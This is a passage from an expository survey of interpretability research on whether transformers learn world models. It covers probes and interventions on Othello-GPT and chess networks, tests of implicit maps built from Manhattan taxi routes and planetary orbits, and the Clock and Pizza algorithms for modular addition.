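The result was 92%. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information about changes of colour, which is the hard part of the task.

### Changing the board from inside

A network might contain the position without using it to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of a single disc in the network's internal representation, while leaving the list of moves as it was. They took the activations *x* at the latest move, calculated how far the probe's output was from the altered position, and adjusted the activations step by step to reduce this error *L*:

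*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *α* sets the size of each step. A change in one layer did not last, because the next layer partly restored the original colour, so they repeated the procedure in later layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. If there were five legal moves, for example, they took the network's top five predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing.

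Across 1,000 test cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered position. The intervention reduced this to 0.12, so the network was now predicting legal moves for a board that did not match the moves it had received.

Another 1,000 cases used positions that cannot occur in a legal game, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This means the predictions must depend on what the network represents as being on the squares. In the first result, the intervention might instead have made the activations resemble those from a different game, so that the network predicted the moves that usually follow in games like that one. That cannot explain the result for impossible positions, because no legal game leads to them.

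However, the test on impossible positions does not show that the network applies one general rule. Whether a move is legal depends on individual lines of discs, and a position that is impossible as a whole can consist of common lines. A network with a separate rule for every line could also pass this test.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler intervention, adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, so Li and colleagues' result was probably not a side effect of their more complicated procedure.

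The network also seems to have only one linear representation of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) took the network's activations, removed the directions their probes had found, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three states. The network could still have a second representation that linear probes cannot read.

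### Human games, chess and larger models

All these results come from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on championship games between people, but had only about 140,000 of them. This copy's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes were wrong about at least 9.4% of squares. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues' techniques also worked poorly on a network trained on human games. The evidence that Li and colleagues' copy tracks the board is therefore much weaker, and the copy has also done badly in tests on sequences of moves.

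Karvonen suspected that the problem was too little data, and switched to chess because many more human games are available. He trained a 16-layer transformer on the written records of 16 million games, one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). Probes on an untrained network were right about roughly 75% of squares.

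Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and removed it from the network's internal board. Before this change, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. After the change, 92.0% were legal. The effect is large but less precise than in Othello. Removing one pawn also made the representation of the other pawns less distinct.

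The chess network also represented how good the players were. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then had the network play the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, in games that started with 20 random moves. The network won 16.7% of these games, but 43.2% when he added a "high skill" direction to its activations. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had made the players look weak, so the network predicted weak moves. If so, the 16.7% win rate understated how well the network could already play.

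In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral, which have billions of weights. After training on the full set of about 20 million random games, each model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

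Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a mapping that aligned the activations of one model with those of another. After alignment, the similarity between models trained on random games ranged from 73% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison had been trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their top predictions were illegal. Networks can evidently have similar activations without reliably predicting legal moves. The comparison also included no interventions, so it does not show that the models use a representation of the board.

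### How the network works out the board

Nanda and colleagues found a simple mechanism that produces part of Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already been played. Immediately after these heads, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, which fits the coding of discs as "mine" and "yours".

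The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one flipped disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. Measured against that altered position, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

To work out the colours, the network uses at least some local rules. Jennifer Lin and three collaborators, whose 2024 work Singh and colleagues extend, found a neuron in the second layer that follows this one:

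If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so "yours" means black. If B4 and C4 held white discs and D4 held a black one, the move traps the two white discs and turns them black. Every square the rule changes is now black, so the rule is right. A single neuron can check the three conditions with a weighted sum. If each condition that holds adds 1 and the neuron's threshold is 2.5, the neuron responds only when all three hold.

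But the rule does not check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, or whether there is a disc on D4. For example, Black may have played A4 to trap a white disc on B5 against a black one on C6. If D4 is empty, white discs on B4 and C4 stay white, but the rule still shifts them towards black. Lin's group found that when the rule is wrong, the network takes more layers to reach the right colours, as other rules outweigh the mistake. Their best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

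The last stage of the computation goes from the position to the legal moves. In the network's own coding, a move on square *s* is legal if *s* is empty and, for some direction *d* and some number *n* ≥ 1,

*s* + *d*, …, *s* + *nd* are "yours", and *s* + (*n* + 1)*d* is "mine".

Writing this out for every square, direction and length gives 1,036 patterns. Lin's group found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect one or more patterns that make a particular move legal. Such neurons in layers five to seven covered 75.2% of all the patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard. Switching off pattern neurons in layers four to seven lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the final layer raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so the neurons there make legal moves less likely. Lin's group suspected that they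 help to spread the probability evenly over all the legal moves, which training on random games rewards.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by describing each neuron with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the disc on E2 mine?" They allowed at most four questions in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-described neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

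They also tested whether individual rules have the effects that the trees predict. For each playable square, they chose a pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that detect it. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when this pattern was present and 3.1 points when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore have some of the pattern-specific effect that the trees predict. But the network's predictions remained 99.4% accurate even when the chosen pattern was present, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

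More than half the neurons in the sixth layer did not fit a short tree. Some may follow longer rules, and others may make sense only as part of a group. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not work by local rules. So "bag of heuristics" describes a substantial part of Othello-GPT, but probably not all of it.

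### Do many local rules mean that there is no world model?

A network built from many local rules can still have a world model. The rule about A4 changes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4. It is part of how the network builds its board, and the interventions show that the predictions depend on that board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Othello-GPT has a world model by this definition, regardless of how it computes the board.

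A stronger objection is that the network does not always need its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network had often computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board position. Few squares are empty by then and more of them are playable, so simpler rules may be enough. But interventions on the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore make a quick first estimate of the legal moves and use the board to refine it.

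People who commented on the work of Lin's group also questioned whether local rules are the opposite of an algorithm. They compared the network to a fast circuit for addition. At school we add two numbers from right to left, carrying as we go. A fast circuit works out all the carries at once. For binary numbers *a* and *b*, there is a carry into position *i* if, for some lower position *j*,

*a*_j = *b*_j = 1, and *a*_k or *b*_k is 1 for every *k* between *j* and *i*.

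The circuit checks every possible *j* in parallel. Someone who looked at its parts one by one would find many small, seemingly unrelated checks and nothing resembling addition. Yet the circuit always gives the right answer, and one short formula describes all its parts.

The comparison works well for the last stage of Othello-GPT's computation because the rule for legal moves has the same form as the rule for carries. A move is legal if at least one of many patterns is present. A complete set of accurate pattern detectors would therefore be equivalent to the rule for legal moves, written out square by square.

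The comparison with an adding circuit works less well for the colours of the discs. Every check in the adding circuit is correct, but the rule about A4 is sometimes wrong and other rules have to correct it, so "heuristic" is the right word for it. Such mistakes may explain some of the network's rare illegal predictions, which a simple Othello program would never make, though Lin's group had not yet traced the errors to particular rules.

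The commenters gave a reason why Othello-GPT could not replay the game move by move. In a transformer, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, even for previous moves. A component in the fourth layer that computed which discs a move flips would need the colours of the discs before that move. Those colours depend on the component's own results for previous moves, which it cannot read. Each step of the replay would therefore need another layer, but the network has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

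A network of this design could not have run a move-by-move algorithm, so the lack of one does not show that training went wrong. Rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best it can do. Results from other networks are consistent with this. Singh and colleagues report that Dean Hazineh and others found a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer transformer, and that the representation became stronger with more layers. In Karvonen's chess networks, the representation of the board was most accurate at the sixth layer of an eight-layer network and only reached similar accuracy at the twelfth layer of a 16-layer one.

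None of this shows that a short formula generates Othello-GPT's rules, as one does for the adding circuit. There is some evidence of common structure in the board representation. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and these could in principle be unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that combines a vector *r*_s for each square with a vector *f*_c for each state. It scores the claim that square *s* is in state *c* as

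*r*_sᵀ *B* *f*_c,

where *B* is a matrix computed from the activations. The same three state vectors serve for every square.

This probe was also 99% accurate, with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Its vectors for the squares reflected the rows and columns of the board, and interventions based on them left almost no errors. However, the reduction in parameters exaggerates how much structure the squares share. Two directions per square are enough to distinguish three states, so the linear probes need only 128 directions, compared with the 104 that Lee and colleagues' probe uses. The network's representation of the board is more organised than a list of unrelated facts about squares, but not much more compact.

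### Tracking the board and knowing the rules

The internal evidence best supports the claim that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. The local rules explain how it does this and give no reason to doubt that it does. The claim that it uses one compact algorithm has much less support. Playing legal moves is not enough to show that it uses one, and the rules that misfire are evidence against one for the colours of the discs, though such an algorithm might still exist alongside these rules.

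It is less clear whether the network knows the rules of Othello. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, separate three of them: a disc must go on an empty square, it must trap an opposing disc, and it must belong to the player whose turn it is. They found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to moves that break these rules stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. Using linear probes, they could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation. They did not intervene on the directions the probes found, so it is unknown whether the network uses them.

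A more specific weakness is that Othello-GPT makes more errors after a pass. The record of a game does not mark passes, but anyone who knows the rules can infer one when a player has no legal move. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass, so errors were more than twenty times as common. The network still predicts a legal move after most passes, where simply counting odd and even moves would give the wrong player's turn.

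Chawla and colleagues give evidence that a network can represent the board separately from the rules. They trained transformers on pairs of games, such as standard Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The networks represented the board in closely related ways in both games. A probe trained on one game could be used to change the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game. Some openings are legal in both games but lead to different positions. For these, the researchers found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and they could switch the rules the network applied by changing it.

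It is reasonable to say that Othello-GPT knows the rules if this means that it can usually work out which moves are legal from the position, but not if it means having a single general rule for trapping discs that applies to every square. The pattern neurons are tied to particular squares, and a person who had learned Othello this way would have to learn the same rule again for each part of the board.

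*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden internal model of both the board and the rules. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that large language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show that the network has a representation of the board that plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model does not by itself justify saying that the network understands. This last reading fits the evidence better. The experiments support a claim of understanding for Othello if the word means only that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves. None of them tested whether it grasps why the rules produce the positions they do.

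## Can accurate prediction hide a false picture of the world?

Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves, and probes can read the board from its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found networks that do well on both measures but fail in ways that a correct picture of their domain should prevent. Their tests use only a network's outputs, so in this case behaviour counted against a judgement that internal evidence had supported.

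### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Their simplest example is a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and a move is legal if the column still has room. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes an illegal move only if it picks a full column. With 1,000 rows, more than 99% of possible positions have no full column, so its moves are nearly always legal.

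Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the rules if its predictions are perfect, meaning that after every possible sequence of moves it gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one. But a network can come very close to this standard and still be far from recovering the rules.

Two different states of a game can have the same legal next moves. Suppose a column has room for four more discs on one board and five on another. The legal moves in that column would be the same on both boards until four more discs had gone into it. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from only one of the two states, but that sequence may be long.

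Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state, so both routes in a pair should allow the same continuations. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only moves it gives a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any of these moves falls below 1% after the second route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

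The distinction test uses two different states. Let *T* be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and let *M* be the set that the network accepts after the first but not the second. *T*\* and *M*\* contain only the shortest of these, the ones that stop at the first move that makes a difference. Then

recall = |*T*\* ∩ *M*| / |*T*\*| and precision = |*M*\* ∩ *T*| / |*M*\*|.

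Recall is the share of real differences that appear in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real. The random Connect-4 program would pass every compression test but have zero recall, because its predictions never change.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. A second learned from shortest routes after the researchers randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random walks.

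The shortest-path network seemed to have learned the city's layout well. 97% of its routes between new pairs of endpoints were the shortest possible. The table compares the three networks. The last column gives the share of valid routes when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
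|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 69% were. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes had a detour at that rate. The fall therefore suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. Detours affected the random-walk network much less, and 74% of its routes were still valid when three turns in four were detours.

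The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm invented a street only when real ones could not account for a route. Even the random-walk network's map was full of streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, and drew a map from those. This map was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes.

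The compression score depends on the 1% cut-off, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise as ad hoc. The choice matters a great deal for the random-walk network, which scored 0.79 for compression with a cut-off of 0.01% and still got 1.00 and 0.97 for distinction. The case against the two shortest-path networks is stronger, because their recall was at most 0.34 at every cut-off that Vafa and colleagues tried.

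### Othello and logic puzzles

The same tests gave very different results for the two Othello networks described in the previous section. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, with 0.99 precision and 1.00 recall for distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, with 0.65 precision and 0.27 recall for distinction. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97% of the other network's. Probes had also read the board less accurately from the championship network, so the two kinds of evidence agree in this case.

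Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. They also gave each model two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was possible. On this compression test, GPT-4 scored 0.21, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. No model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

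These scores are weaker evidence of a false picture than the taxi results are. Judging whether a statement is possible is a different task from working out a seating plan, and a model could correctly represent which arrangements are still possible but reason badly about them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Inside the taxi networks

A network can produce bad routes because its map is wrong, or because it fails to track its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same taxi networks to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction *u*. In the random-walk network, matching activations to the nearest average identified 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits.

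They then tested whether the network uses this information. They put the taxi at an intersection *X*, one turn from its destination, and chose another intersection *Y* from which a different turn would reach the same destination. They changed the activations *h* to

*h* + 1.5*u*_Y − 1.5*u*_X.

In 93.0% of 200 cases, the network now chose the turn that was correct from *Y*. It never did so without the change, and it did so in 8.0% of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. The network also encodes how streets connect intersections. Linear probes predicted where a legal turn would lead with 89.2% accuracy, even from intersections excluded from the probes' training.

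The random-walk network has a good map and uses it, but it sometimes gets its location wrong. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true location weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. In the test rides, 57.4% of departures from the map happen after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. Such situations make up only 5.4% of all situations in the test rides and 0.1% in ordinary training routes.

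This may also explain why the earlier check with random errors was misleading. When a network represents the wrong location, it makes turns that fit another part of the city, rather than isolated random errors.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar problem with the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Keeping the routes the same and moving only the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore come from errors later in a long ride, even when the network has recognised that the two routes lead to the same place.

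The low compression score was a reason to doubt that the random-walk network has an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues' finding undercuts that reason, so the claim that the network has an accurate map is justified again. The finding does not justify the claim that the network navigates reliably, because it does produce illegal routes. The network also still has not recovered the street map by Vafa and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the sequences a network generates.

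The network probably has other problems besides losing track of its location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. But compression rose only from 0.524 to 0.691, and success on a severe detour test only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The internal evidence supports the original verdict on the two shortest-path networks. By the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. A linear probe read the shortest-path network's location with 92.3% accuracy, but changing the activations along the probe's directions produced the intended turn in only 20.5% of cases. The network therefore contained information about location but made little use of it. Both networks represented the direction of the destination, which helps explain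 how they could find short routes without a good map.

The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The network trained on routes with traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens, including repeats, while the random-walk network processed 4.7 billion. The kind of route likely matters because predicting a random walk well requires knowing every legal turn at an intersection, whereas following a shortest path requires knowing only one good turn.

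Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 squares. They erased the activations for all past direction words, such as "east", and tested whether a network trained on random walks could still complete a loop. For loops of four or more steps, the network failed when they erased the activations in early layers but succeeded every time when they did so from the eighth layer on, so by then it had computed its position. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction words in all 12 layers.

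### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity needed no cut-off because they looked for outright errors. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had a program play against them. The program made only legal moves, choosing those after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the program forced an illegal move from one trained on 16 million human games in 66.7% of games that began with 20 random moves and 86.4% of those that began with 60.

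These failures show that the network doesn't always follow the rules of chess, but not that it tracks the board incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from the network and used a second program that chose moves to confuse the probes. Only 19.3% of the illegal moves this program drew from the same network would have been legal on the board the probes read. As with the taxi network, information about the true state was often present when the network made a mistake.

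Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board read by the probes plays no causal role in choosing moves. But they read it only from the last layer. In the random-walk taxi network, location was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48, while changing it worked best at layer 11. A chess network could likewise use its board in earlier layers, which would fit Karvonen's success in changing a network's moves by removing a piece from its internal board.

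### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network may also have a picture that suits its training task and is little help with related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read activations. The researchers fine-tune a network, which means training it a little further, on many small sets of examples in which the right answer depends only on the state. They then examine its answers to new inputs. If φ(*x*) is the state that input *x* leads to and *m*(*x*) is the network's answer, two probabilities should be high:

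P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)) and P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) given φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

For quantities that vary continuously, such as positions and speeds, they use a version that compares how similar the answers are.

Their main case was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would be next. It was extremely accurate, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet:

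*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The inductive bias probe gave little sign that the network relied on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that Newton's laws use.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, even though it had been given 1% of the true values. For a larger collection of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When it was used on the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

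That comparison favours the simple method, which was given the planet's mass. The network had to infer the mass from the few forces it received, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The failure in our own solar system is harder to explain this way, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses made no difference.

A small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results. The models received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, with no hint that the values were forces. Newton's law was surely in their training text, so the poor results are better evidence that they failed to apply the law than that they had not learned it.

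Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. After fine-tuning, the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. This suggests that the networks group boards by what a player can do next, but it does not show that they fail to represent the full board. When the researchers trained a transformer to tell which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 75.4% if it had not. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the random-walk taxi network, which represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. That network also has an accurate map, and the grouping limits the damage when it mistakes one intersection for another.

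### Kepler's picture and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit network's failure, starting with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the token vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two, so the network had to learn which places were close together. A linear probe on the trained network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

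Liu and colleagues think this distortion prevents the network from learning the law of gravity, which depends on distance. It can't be the full explanation, because the network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have compensated for much of the distortion. But it is still a defect in how the researchers set up the task, and it weakens any general conclusion about what transformers can learn.

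In a simpler task with one coordinate, the spatial map improved with more training data and fewer intervals. Liu and colleagues also gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then built up quickly over a predicted orbit, but adding noise to the positions during training largely solved this.

Whether the new networks represented forces depended on how many past positions they could use. Two are enough in principle. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

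*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* is now the planet's position relative to the sun and *a* is the acceleration that gravity produces. A network that receives only two positions therefore has a good reason to compute the force. One that receives 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The results from linear probes matched this expectation. With two positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, they recovered the force with about 0.9 and the ellipse with 0.998. The evidence is therefore the difference between a good fit and a nearly perfect one. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing these representations would change the predictions, so their results show what the networks encode more clearly than what they use.

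If the probes are right, the network with 100 positions has an accurate but incomplete picture of orbits. Planets move very nearly in ellipses, and a network can represent this shape without representing the force that causes it. On this reading, the network has learned the shape of orbits but not Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that represents forces could handle situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. On the orbits they did test, the network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant picking the one with the poorer representation of force.

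## Can two networks give the same answers by different algorithms?

Liu and colleagues' orbit networks differed inside, but they also received different inputs and were not equally accurate. A cleaner comparison needs networks that learn the same task and get every answer right. Researchers have found such networks for modular addition, where *a* + *b* modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

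### From memorised answers to a rule

Modular addition is a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

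In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

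### The Clock

The trained network turns each number into an angle. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The number *a* becomes the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*)

on a circle, and *b* becomes a point in the same way. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates according to two identities from trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

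sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

These are the coordinates of a point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. A full turn brings a point back to the same position, so the sum starts again from zero at 113.

For each possible answer *c*, the network computes the score

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is a weighted sum of two values that the network already has, so the output weights can compute it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer, but the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. Wrong answers that come close at one frequency mostly do worse at the others, so the right answer stands out in the total. Researchers now call this method the Clock.

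Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines without changing the network's accuracy.

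### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*. A transformer can do this with attention, which scales information from one number by an amount that can depend on the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. Before the MLP layer, these networks could only add the two points together, but they still learned to get every sum right. Zhong and colleagues called the networks' method the Pizza.

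The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two points:

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in the last brackets is a direction that depends only on *a* + *b*, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two thin wedges on opposite sides of the centre, like slices of a pizza.

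The factor in front of the direction depends on *a* − *b* and gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are close together on the circle, the midpoint is near the edge and its slice is easy to identify. If they are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet.

The network still has to double the angle, because the line is at half the angle of the answer. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. In a simple version, a midpoint (*x*, *y*) gives

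*u* = |*x*| − |*y*| and *v* = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2,

and the score for *c* is

*u* cos *wc* + *v* sin *wc* ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Two MLP neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive and one for negative inputs. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this circuit in real networks.

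On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30°. For 10 + 3, the number 10 is at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, which is (0, 1). The Clock computes

0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza takes the midpoint, (0.250, 0.067), and gets *u* = 0.183 and *v* = 0.095. The score for 1 is then 0.183 × 0.866 + 0.095 × 0.5 = 0.206, slightly more than the 0.183 for 12. The table compares this sum with two others.

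| Sum | Midpoint | Clock, right answer | Clock, runner-up | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | (−0.933, −0.250) | 1 | 0.866 | 0.768 | 0.683 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.250, 0.067) | 1 | 0.866 | 0.206 | 0.183 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.866 | 0 | 0 |

The midpoints for 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 lie on the same line but on opposite sides of the centre, and taking absolute values removes that difference. For 10 + 4, the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero.

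Real Pizza networks avoid this failure by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network's accuracy was 100% with six circles but fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measurements. The first, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of a network's score for the right answer among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread of that score among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, because the Pizza's score depends on the difference. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network.

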